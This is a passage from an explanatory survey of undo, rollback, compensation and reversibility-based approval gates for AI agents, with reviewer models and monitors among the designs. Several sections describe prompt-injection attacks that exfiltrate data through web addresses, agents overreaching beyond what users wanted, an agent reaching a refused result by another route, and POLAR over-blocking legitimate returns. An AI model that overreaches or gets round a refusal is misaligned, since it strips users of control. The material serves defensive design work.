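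The tester has to decide in advance what counts as the state. Waghmare and Sufi compared rows and tables in SQLite but ignored the layout of the database file, which is reasonable because no user would notice a difference there. The state of a shared spreadsheet should include its permissions, and the state of a Git project should include any unfinished merges. If the tester compares only the visible text, a rollback that loses either can still pass.

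Evaluations should count refusals to roll back separately from successes and failures. A tool that refused every rollback would never destroy a colleague's work, but it would also repair nothing. How many refusals are acceptable depends on who has to deal with them. An editor can resolve four conflicting paragraphs in a few minutes, while 4,000 conflicting customer records would keep an office busy for weeks.

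The test should also use the accounts, tools and quantities that a real accident would involve. If the agent is expected to repair its own mistakes, the rollback must work with the agent's permissions, not only with an administrator's. The test should include mistakes made through a shell script as well as through the agent's editing tool, since checkpoints may cover only the editing tool. The tester should also time a restore of 50,000 files, not just one. PocketOS's data survived, but restore time still mattered because its customers needed their bookings on Saturday morning.

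Some hard cases remain largely untested. Waghmare and Sufi did not examine crashes during a rollback, people writing at the same time, or copies that expire before anyone asks for them. A company can test all three on a spare copy of its system and have the agent's account try to delete the snapshots there. If the deletion succeeds, the company should move the snapshots out of the agent's reach before relying on the other results.

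## Messages, payments and other effects that leave the system

Quarantine works because the held item stays where its owner can reach it. A sent email is on somebody else's server and a payment is in somebody else's account, so the agent can't quarantine them.

Developers can still hold a message or payment before it leaves the system, or plan how to compensate for it afterwards.

### Holding a message before it leaves

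Gmail waits before sending a message, and its "Undo send" button cancels the message during that wait. Users have 30 seconds to press it, according to the blogger miclchen in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* After that, Gmail sends the message, which is then as irreversible as one sent without a delay.

A 30-second delay before a message goes out is long enough for a person who notices a missing attachment just after clicking "send". It helps less with an agent because, as miclchen points out, an agent can make a hundred such mistakes in a minute. If it makes them at a steady rate and somebody notices after a minute, the first 50 messages have already gone out.

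For longer holds, miclchen proposes a layer of software between the agent and every service it uses. Emails become drafts, chat messages wait in a queue, calendar events become tentative, and edits to shared documents become suggestions. A reviewer releases them in batches. In miclchen's example, a recruiting agent answers eight candidates, schedules three interviews, updates five candidates' records and sends the hiring manager a summary. All 17 changes wait for the reviewer, who might need three to five minutes to check an hour of the agent's work.

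That is a guess, but it allows a rough calculation. miclchen estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes, so reviewing an agent's 200 emails a day would take 20 to 50 minutes and, at $60 an hour, cost $20 to $50. If one email in 200 contains a mistake that would cost $500, and the reviewer catches half of these mistakes, the review saves $250 a day on average. If a typical mistake costs only $20, the review saves $10 and isn't worth doing. The catch rate matters as much as these dollar amounts, and it may fall if the reviewer starts to skim after approving many harmless emails.

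The delay can also cause problems. An email that the agent drafts at 2 p.m. may not go out until 3 p.m., which is fine for a newsletter but not for a reply to a guest locked out of a hotel room. A held payment can miss its due date, and if the reviewer goes home at five, anything still in the queue stays there until morning.

Holding an action can also lead the agent to make mistakes. When an email is held, the software can tell the agent that it is still pending, or let the agent carry on as if it had been sent. The second approach keeps the agent working, but the agent may write follow-ups that refer to an email the reviewer later rejects. For example, an agent might offer a candidate an interview on Tuesday and then confirm Tuesday with the interviewer. If the reviewer rejects the offer but releases the confirmation, the interviewer will wait for somebody who never got an invitation. A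 review queue should therefore show which items depend on each other.

With files, developers can choose between holding a change and applying it immediately. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a command-line program that takes instructions in plain English. The design applies each of the agent's changes at once and stores the old version, because keeping changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them would hide them from other programs.

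GoEX, an early system for running agents' tool calls, offers a similar choice for database changes. The system, built at the University of California, Berkeley (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), can leave a transaction open until the user accepts the change, which guarantees that the user can cancel it but may make other people wait. Or it can make the change at once and reverse it later with a second command. An email can only be held before it is sent.

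NaSh's design blocks outside calls unless the user permits them. To avoid repeated interruptions, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that the program skip the first outside call, run everything that doesn't depend on it, and then prompt the user once for all the waiting calls. In their example, a data-analysis script that makes four outside calls would need only one prompt. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer a preview of what a call would change, as some cloud services already do with "dry runs". A preview could show a user that an email addressed to "team" would go to 4,000 people.

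### Repairing mail that people have already read

Holding messages doesn't help if a mistake is discovered after people have read them. Brown and Patterson addressed this problem in *Undo for Operators* (2003) by building an email server with an undo function for administrators. Their main concern was human error, which caused roughly 20 to 50 percent of system outages according to the estimates they cite.

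Imagine that on Monday an agent sets up a spam filter badly. The filter discards a supplier's invoices and lets through a fake message from a bank. The administrator discovers this on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's snapshot would remove the faulty filter, but it would also lose two days of everyone's mail. Brown and Patterson's system avoids this loss in three steps:

1. *Rewind.* The system returns the whole server, including its operating system, to its state before the mistake.
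2. *Repair.* The administrator corrects the filter, and can make any other change that seems necessary.
3. *Replay.* The system repeats the deliveries and user requests it has recorded since Monday, this time on the repaired server.

A program between the users and the server records each request so that it can be replayed later. It records what the user wanted rather than what the server did, because the server may have handled the request wrongly. When the system replays the two days, the supplier's invoices arrive again and the corrected filter lets them through. Messages that users deleted on Tuesday stay deleted.

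However, replay can change things that people have already seen. The corrected filter removes the fake bank message, but an employee, Ana, read it on Tuesday and finds it missing on Wednesday. Brown and Patterson compare this to the paradoxes in time-travel stories. If nobody had opened the message, its disappearance would be harmless and the intended result of the repair. The system therefore records each time it shows something to a user, as well as each change. If replay contradicts what a user saw, the system runs a compensation written for that kind of application. For Ana, this could be a note in her inbox explaining that the message was fraudulent and the administrator has removed it.

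The note explains the state of the mailbox but doesn't undo anything Ana did after reading the message. If she sent the fraudsters the company's bank details, somebody still has to call the bank. The administrator can at least check the record to see who opened the message, and so whom to ask.

The system slowed the server only slightly, and a single disk could hold days or weeks of its records. It suits email because people use a mail server through a small set of standard requests. It would be much harder to build for a coding agent, which can run almost any program.

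### Compensating steps

Some tasks involve several companies, none of which will let an outsider roll back its systems. A travel agent cannot ask an airline to lock a seat, a hotel to lock a room and a railway to lock a ticket until the whole trip is settled. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published the *saga*, a way to organize long tasks like this. A saga splits the task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for all the completed steps, most recent first. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to AI agents.

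Here is a saga for a trip to Germany, with invented prices:

| Step | Price | Compensating step | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book flight to Berlin | $900 | Cancel flight | $150 |
| 2. Book Berlin hotel | $600 | Cancel hotel | $50 |
| 3. Book train to Cologne | $80 | Cancel train | $10 |
| 4. Book Cologne hotel | $300 | Cancel hotel | $0 |

The agent books the flight and the Berlin hotel, but the train is sold out, so it never tries the fourth step. It cancels the hotel and gets $550 back, then cancels the flight and gets $750 back. The traveller has no leftover bookings but has lost $200.

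Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first might void the discount and raise the hotel's fee.

Cancelling everything is often a poor response. If a bus to Cologne costs $100, booking it is better than losing $200 in cancellation fees. Chang and Geng's system replans only the affected part of the trip. The agent could also have booked the train first. If the train is sold out one time in five and the other bookings always succeed, cancellation fees average $40 when the agent books the train third and zero when it books the train first. By the same reasoning, the agent should book a non-refundable ticket last, so that no later failure can make it useless.

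Each step of a saga can affect other people before the whole saga finishes. While the agent held the Berlin room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the room doesn't bring that guest back. Failures can also be unclear. If the railway's website stops responding instead of reporting that the train is sold out, the agent may or may not have a ticket and has to find out before doing anything else. The hotel's cancellation page can fail too, so the software needs to store the list of outstanding cancellations and keep trying, or ask a person to step in.

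An agent can plan around fees and deadlines only if it knows them before it books. Gyawali and colleagues propose that services provide this information in their programming interfaces. Each request for an action would have a matching request to undo it, and the service's reply would include an "undo context" with the conditions, such as a time limit. Some services could undo an action but not refund the payment. If an airline allowed 24 hours to cancel, a hotel 48 and a railway two, a booking service that used all three would report a two-hour limit for the whole trip, so a reviewer would know to check it within that time.

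No service has to offer such an interface, and NaSh's version is only a proposal. A cloud company might welcome it, since customers ask for help when they delete things by mistake. But an airline that earns money from cancellation fees has less reason to make cancelling easy.

### Letting a language model write the undo step

A programmer can write the compensating steps for a travel website once, but an agent may call thousands of services. In GoEX, Patil and colleagues had a language model propose an undo request for each new action. The user would let the action run, look at the result, and then keep or undo it. Patil and colleagues argue that checking a result is often easier than checking a plan, though they accept that this may not be true of an audit report.

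GoEX records whether each undo request worked, so that the model should be "wrong at most once" for each kind of action. One failed undo matters little for a calendar entry, but it could lose a lot of money on a bank transfer. Developers who need a guarantee can supply their own list of actions with undo requests and restrict the agent to that list.

Patil and colleagues count deleting a Slack message as undoing the send, which Waghmare and Sufi would reject because somebody may have read it. For email, Patil and colleagues claim only that GoEX limits the damage, for example by letting an agent read mail but not send it. This is safe but prevents the agent from doing much of an assistant's job.

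Chang and Geng focus on a different weakness. A language model can lose track of what it has already done, and an agent that has forgotten a hotel booking will not cancel it. Their system, SagaLLM, records every completed step outside the model, along with the information needed to compensate for it and the dependencies between steps. Separate agents check each result, and a failed check triggers the compensating steps.

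Chang and Geng tested four language models in March 2025 on planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. In one problem, a friend named Pat has to collect guests from Boston airport, and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from it. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting off for the airport at about 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but left the driving times unchanged. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident alert correctly, but they also call OpenAI o1's plan feasible.

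These results support keeping a record outside the model, at least for models of that generation. They provide little evidence about compensation, because the problems involved hypothetical schedules, and nobody booked or cancelled anything. Chang and Geng describe a travel-booking system only to illustrate the design.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation method on simulated customer service. Six models handled airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and task area. The compensation method raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations and lowered it in the other 11. It helped four of the six models on airline tasks, but the two strongest models did worse in all three areas. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.211.

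The scores measure how well agents completed tasks, so they may miss harm that compensation prevented. Kang and colleagues also warn that their version of SagaLLM is not a validated reproduction. Still, the drop for the stronger models makes sense if they had fewer mistakes to compensate for, since an unnecessary compensation cancels something the customer wanted.

### Allowing only steps that can be undone

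A developer can also prevent an agent from taking actions that would need compensation. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *STRATUS* for agents that repair failures in cloud services. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it and a third tries to fix it. A fourth, the undo agent, reverses fixes that make things worse.

STRATUS measures the severity of a failure as a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. Before a repair, it records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS adds each change to a stack. If the severity is higher afterwards, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the changes, newest first. Otherwise, the changes stay. A saga also reverses steps in this order, but STRATUS aims to restore the exact earlier state.

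STRATUS, a tool for managing servers, allows an action only if it has a matching undo. It rejects a destructive command or converts it into a recoverable one, for example by quarantining a file on a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues prove that a repair, whether completed or reversed, never leaves the severity above its starting level. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. They acknowledge that a perfect undo is hard in practice, especially for interactions with the outside world, and that some operations would need compensating actions instead.

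The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it, which raises the severity from 15 to 30 until the undo brings it back to 15. They treat the rise as hidden because the other agents never see it, but customers might. If the service handles orders for a shop, people who couldn't buy anything during that time may have gone elsewhere.

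On two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS fixed problems at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues credit much of its success on complex problems to being able to undo a failed attempt and try another. A review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), lists this kind of rollback among practices for making agents reliable, but notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Cloud services are also well suited to rollback because their software already records a desired state and brings the machines into line with it, whereas email has no similar mechanism.

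### When the user changes the request

An agent may do everything right and still have to undo it because the user wants something else. Suppose it has emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study how much such a change has to cost. They sort actions into four classes:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.
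- Reversible actions, which have an exact opposite.
- Compensable actions, such as a booking that the agent can cancel for a fee or an email that it can correct with another.
- Irreversible actions, for which compensation is impossible or too expensive.

They prove that if a compensable action conflicts with the new request, the agent cannot avoid the loss involved in compensating for it, and if an irreversible action conflicts, the agent cannot fully satisfy the request. Both results follow almost immediately from the definitions, but they are useful in practice. Once the agent has acted, a more capable model cannot reduce these losses. Before that, a developer can reduce them by adding a cancellation tool or leaving irreversible steps until late in the task, and the agent can ask whether the user is sure about the dinner.

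Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back an agent should go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, then makes a new plan from there. If going further back never takes less effort, returning to this point takes the least effort.

The rule isn't necessarily the cheapest way to adapt. If the agent emailed the indoor proposal and then booked a band that would also play outdoors, following the rule means it has to cancel the band too and pay the fee. Undoing only the conflicting actions would avoid this, and Chen and colleagues are exploring a version of STRATUS in which a language model chooses which changes to reverse. The model could choose wrongly, for example by keeping a van the agent had hired to take guests to the old venue.

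The experiments used three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The agent was DeepSeek-V3, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Average score | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow it from now on but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
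| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the earliest conflict scored about as well as starting again, and the small difference could be due to chance. But the agent seldom had more than one step to discard, because the new request always arrived just after its first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. In a separate simulation without a real language model, the request came after all such actions had finished. Going back to the earliest conflict then discarded 2.1 steps on average, compared with 7.7 for starting again, and every method produced results of similar quality.

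The benefit also depends on the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 2.07 when it went back to the earliest conflict and 2.08 when it ignored the user. Going back to a well-chosen point helps little if the agent can't make a good new plan from there.

### Paying twice after a restart

Restoring an agent's memory does not undo what the agent has already done outside the system. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's memory so that it can resume after a crash. If an agent makes a payment and crashes before the next checkpoint, its restored memory contains no record of the payment, and it may pay again.

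Banks and payment companies often use a reference number to prevent duplicate payments. If an ordinary program retries a payment, it sends the same number, and the bank recognizes the repeat. But a language model composes its request again and may make up a new number, which the bank treats as a new payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. All ten runs that resumed from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. The paper also found user reports of related problems, including repeated emails and charges, in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools.

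Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's memory. After a restart, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent tried to make the same payment again, the software would return the bank's original reply without paying again. If the recipient had changed, the software would block the payment until somebody explicitly chose to pay the new recipient. They have not tested this design, and the second model could misjudge whether two payments are the same. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) builds a related safeguard into the software that saves and loads checkpoints, and checks five frameworks against a formal description of how resuming should work.

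A simpler precaution is to let ordinary code create the reference number, for example from the invoice number, so that a retry carries the same number however the agent words its request. This doesn't work for most email, because mail servers generally deliver every copy of a message they receive. The software that sends an agent's email therefore needs its own list of sent messages, stored where restoring the agent's memory cannot erase it.

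## Asking for approval according to reversibility

A log of past payments can stop an agent from paying an invoice twice, but it can't stop the agent from paying the wrong invoice. An action that nobody can undo has to be checked before it runs. An *approval gate* is software that blocks a tool call until a person or a rule allows it. When the agent requests a call, the gate classifies it by how easily somebody could undo it, then runs it, holds it for a person to approve, or refuses it. For example, an agent tidying a shared drive might read 200 files without interruption, move 30 of them to a holding folder and report the move afterwards, and wait for permission before emailing the files' owners.

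Many agents have used a simpler rule. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This rule treats creating an empty test file much like deleting a database.

### Warnings that people stop reading

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (A List Apart, 2007), the designer Aza Raskin argued against confirmation prompts. People who close many documents learn to click "OK" on "Are you sure you want to quit?" out of habit, so they also click it when they have unsaved work. A louder warning only makes them dismiss it faster. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, which is harder to do by habit, but Raskin thought players would then concentrate on typing the name and not on whether they wanted to delete the character. He recommended letting the action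 happen and offering an undo, as Gmail did with deleted mail.

This is convincing for a person's own documents. Readers of the article pointed out that undo gets harder when several people edit the same data, and it can't recall an email that somebody has read. So some warnings have to stay. If undo replaces the others, people will see fewer prompts and may read them more carefully.

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early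 in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, the drop during long sessions is what we would expect if Raskin's argument is right.

Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. A more useful prompt would describe the effect,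 such as "This will delete 614 folders, and no other copy exists."

Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), with 113 people supervising a simulated day of an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, reports that rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

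Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that approval prompts show more clearly whether an action can be reversed, and that software not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who has approved 40 deletions in a row may just be tired, and a program that learns from those clicks could start deleting without asking.

### How often agents do something irreversible

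Requiring approval for irreversible actions alone can reduce the number of prompts only if most actions are reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents of the company's business customers and estimated that only 0.8 percent of them, such as emails to customers, appeared irreversible. If only those calls required approval, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would interrupt its user about four times a day.

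The estimate is rough. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits, so an agent that handles customer email would probably have a much higher share. Claude also classified each call separately, so the estimate would miss harm that builds up over several steps.

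About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, though Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate this. In Claude Code, people rely less on manual approval and more on watching as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Watching works well for file edits, because the user can stop the agent and restore the file, but an email has usually been sent before anyone can interrupt.

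### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi give each of their five classes a suggested policy. The examples below, apart from the email, come from tools they tested for Git and SQLite:

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Listing the changes selected for a Git commit | Run |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Making the commit | Run, then tell the user |
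| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to a result the user accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes selected for a commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending an email, or running a command that can change any database record | Never run without explicit permission |

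R3 also covers changes to access, passwords and the availability of a service. An agent that locks an employee's account would have to ask first, even if unlocking it takes one click.

R3 and R4 calls both require a person's permission, so the distinction between them matters mainly to a company that configures the gate to refuse R4 calls outright. By default, the released software also prompts for R2 calls. For R0 and R1 calls, it leaves the agent program's own rules in place, so the user may still see a prompt.

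The same tool can do both harmless and destructive things, so the gate also needs to check the arguments the agent fills in for each call, such as a file name or a query. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. An ordered list of rules can then lower the class for particular arguments. The first matching rule applies, and if none matches, the call keeps its original class. For example, a rule might give R0 to a simple query that only reads rows. That rule needs to check more than whether the query begins with "SELECT", the usual command for reading, because such a query can also call a function that changes data. A tool that the software doesn't recognize counts as R4.

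A saved copy can also lower the class. Suppose an agent wants to add a line to a private file of meeting notes, and the gate treats the edit as R4 because nothing guarantees a way back:

1. The company declares in advance what to copy, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy.
2. Before the edit, the company's software saves the file and confirms that it has done so.
3. The gate lowers the edit to R1 and records which copy it relied on. The agent makes the edit and the user gets a notice.
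4. If the software can't confirm the copy, the edit stays at R4 and waits for a person.

The gate checks the confirmation, but it doesn't make the copy or test whether the copy is complete. Waghmare and Sufi found in their recovery experiments that an undo can lose state nobody thought to save. Their rules also don't let a copy of one file lower the class of anything else, such as a payment or a message to outsiders.

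### 536 tools and their hints

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8 percent, because an agent may read files a thousand times for each email it sends.

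MCP already lets a tool's developer attach four hints, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Programs should assume the worst case for any hint the developer leaves out. They most often use the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, according to a post on MCP's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

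"Destructive" here means roughly the opposite of "additive", which is different from irreversible. Sending an email destroys nothing but usually can't be undone, while a deleted file can be restored if the service keeps it for 30 days. The hints also provide no way to state that an action can be undone, for how long, or with how much effort or expense.

To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches the outside world became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were marked as destructive in their hints and R1 otherwise. No combination of hints produced R2. Of the 481 tools with hints they could verify, 363 got the same class under both systems and 118 did not.

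Most of the matches are easy ones, since 280 are tools that both systems put in R0. Of the 178 tools that the registry puts in a higher class, the hints give the same class for only 83. The choice of system would change whether the user sees a prompt for 61 tools. The hints would trigger a prompt for 41 tools that the registry would let run, and would let 20 tools run that the registry would stop, including 14 in R4.

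This comparison doesn't show which system is right, because the registry's own classes are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and gave a class to 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because Sufi is one of the registry's two authors and no second person rated the tools. AI also helped draft the registry, and an AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, which Sufi approved in batches. The AI system made mistakes, such as suggesting R0 for a tool that searches a web page but can also save the results to a file.

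The review is still a useful warning about R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. It covered all 31 R1 tools in the registry, and Sufi rated 30 of them higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A company should therefore test the undo for each R1 tool in its own system before letting an agent use it freely.

Hints and registry entries also depend on trust. Model Context Protocol warns that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so programs should ignore hints from untrusted servers. A company that needs a guarantee has to restrict what the tool can access.

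### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then used records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to work out where different gates would have stopped it. The runs came from two public tests, one that simulates customer service and one that includes attacks in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads. An attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of them.

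Their gate included a *session guard*. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the company has approved the destination. This gate would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule that asks for approval whenever a tool writes or changes something would have stopped it in 18 of them.

All 11 additional cases come from simulated tasks in the workplace chat program Slack and depend on how the researchers treat visits to web pages. An attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in a web address, and opening that address sends the data to whoever runs the site, even though it looks like reading. If the gate treats web visits as ordinary reading, it also stops only 18. The result is a good reason to check where a "read" request goes, but it is little evidence of the value of the five classes.

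The gate did not reduce the number of prompts. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have produced 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, both would have produced 1,819. Apparently almost everything the agent changed in those tasks fell into R2 or higher, so sorting the changes into classes exempted none of them from approval. Saving copies of private files removed one prompt.

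The replay left out an approved budget for R2 calls, which might have removed more prompts. Without such a budget, a company that wants fewer prompts has to make more of its actions restorable. For example, an airline could keep a cancelled seat reserved for an hour, so that an agent could cancel a booking and tell the customer how to undo the cancellation.

The replay also doesn't show how people would have answered the prompts. If they had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would have rejected only about four of the 29 harmful actions.

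### Searching for an undo before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues tested against compensation, looks for an undo sequence before it allows a call. Somebody first writes down how the tools in one area, such as airline bookings, can reverse each other. Each entry gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the writer's confidence in it, and POLAR scores a step as follows:

- If another tool exactly reverses the step, the score is *w*.
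- If the step can be undone only under a certain condition, the score is *w* when the current records meet the condition and 0 when they don't.
- If another tool reverses the step at a loss, such as a cancellation fee, the score is *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the size of the loss on a scale from 0 to 1.
- If the step uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

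POLAR works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for a way to undo each one. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks it if that score is below 0.80. A cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead, but with a loss of 0.2 it scores 0.76 and is blocked. A free undo with a confidence of 0.76 would get the same score. A user would want to know whether the low score comes from the loss or from doubt about the undo, so that they can decide whether to accept the loss or test the undo. POLAR does not run the undo to check that it works.

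Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with the same six models and simulated customer-service tasks they had used to test compensation. On airline tasks, four of the models scored 0.11 to 0.18 points higher with POLAR, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. POLAR improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task area. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B lost more than half its score, about as much as it had with compensation.

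A plausible explanation for the retail losses is that POLAR refused actions customers had asked for. It most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which are hard to reverse but which a useful shop agent has to handle. The version in the main experiment refused these calls without giving the customer a chance to confirm.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether the search for an undo caused the airline gains. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, and because the airline list contained none, POLAR blocked nearly every change. The smallest Qwen model gained 0.087 points with this restriction, compared with 0.080 with the full version of POLAR. Weak agents may score better on these tasks simply because a gate stops them from making wrong changes, but nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have caused harm.

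### Letting a second model answer the prompts

Claude Code's *auto mode* considers both the user's request and an action's likely effect, whereas POLAR did not take into account what the customer wanted. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The mode always allows file reads, and it also allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review them through version control. A second language model judges the remaining tool calls and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

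Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and 83 percent in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

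The reviewer can also check the current state before it decides. One Git command discards all uncommitted work, which does no harm if there is none, but a day's worth may be impossible to recover. Auto mode now gives the second model the project's Git status before it judges such a command. Anthropic still advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes systems.

Users who let a language model review an agent's actions give up some control. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that often the only alternative to repeated prompts was a language model whose decisions the user could do little to influence. A fixed rule for a few R4 actions, such as payments above $1,000, would give the user a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

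### Harmless steps that combine

A gate that judges each call separately can allow a series of individually harmless steps that together do something irreversible. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarize customer feedback and share it with a team. It reads the customer records, saves what it needs in a file and emails the result, which includes the customers' personal details. A gate based on reversibility would hold the email for approval, but if the prompt is only "Send email to team?", the user will probably approve it.

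Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read during a task, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. From 285 recorded runs, they estimated how likely each combination is to lead to a violation within the next few steps. On 72 other runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations and raised four false alarms. A language model that judged each step without seeing the earlier ones caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

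The comparison probably favours the monitor, because fixed rules mostly decided what counted as a violation, and they were based on the same three things that the monitor tracks. The rules did not examine the text of emails, and all 100 runs of communication tasks counted as violations, so some of those emails may have been proper. The broader point is still sound, because no check of a single call can reveal what the agent read ten steps earlier.

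According to Model Context Protocol, the same is true of its hints. Whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent does. It is dangerous if the agent can also send data out and reads text from strangers, who can hide instructions in it. The writer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The session guard partly addresses this problem by raising the class of a call after the agent has read data.

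One reversible step can also make another permanent. Suppose an agent moves an old customer folder to the trash, where it will stay for 30 days, and then shortens the retention window to one day to save storage. Each step seems reversible, because somebody could restore the folder or change the setting back, but the next night the system purges the folder. POLAR's score could miss this, since each step has its own inverse. A gate could catch it by keeping a list of the copies that earlier approvals relied on and requiring permission for any call that would delete those copies or shorten their retention.

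Small costs add up in a similar way. A cancellation fee of $10 may be well within the limit for one R2 action, but an agent that cancels 500 bookings will spend $5,000. The approved budget should therefore apply to a whole task or day, not to each action.

If the user refuses a call, the agent may reach the same result by another route, for example by emptying every file in a folder it wasn't allowed to delete. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they object to one action or to the whole approach. Users could also review the plan before the agent starts, so they can see how the steps fit together. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so the gate still has to check each call.

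## Penalizing side effects in the agent's reward

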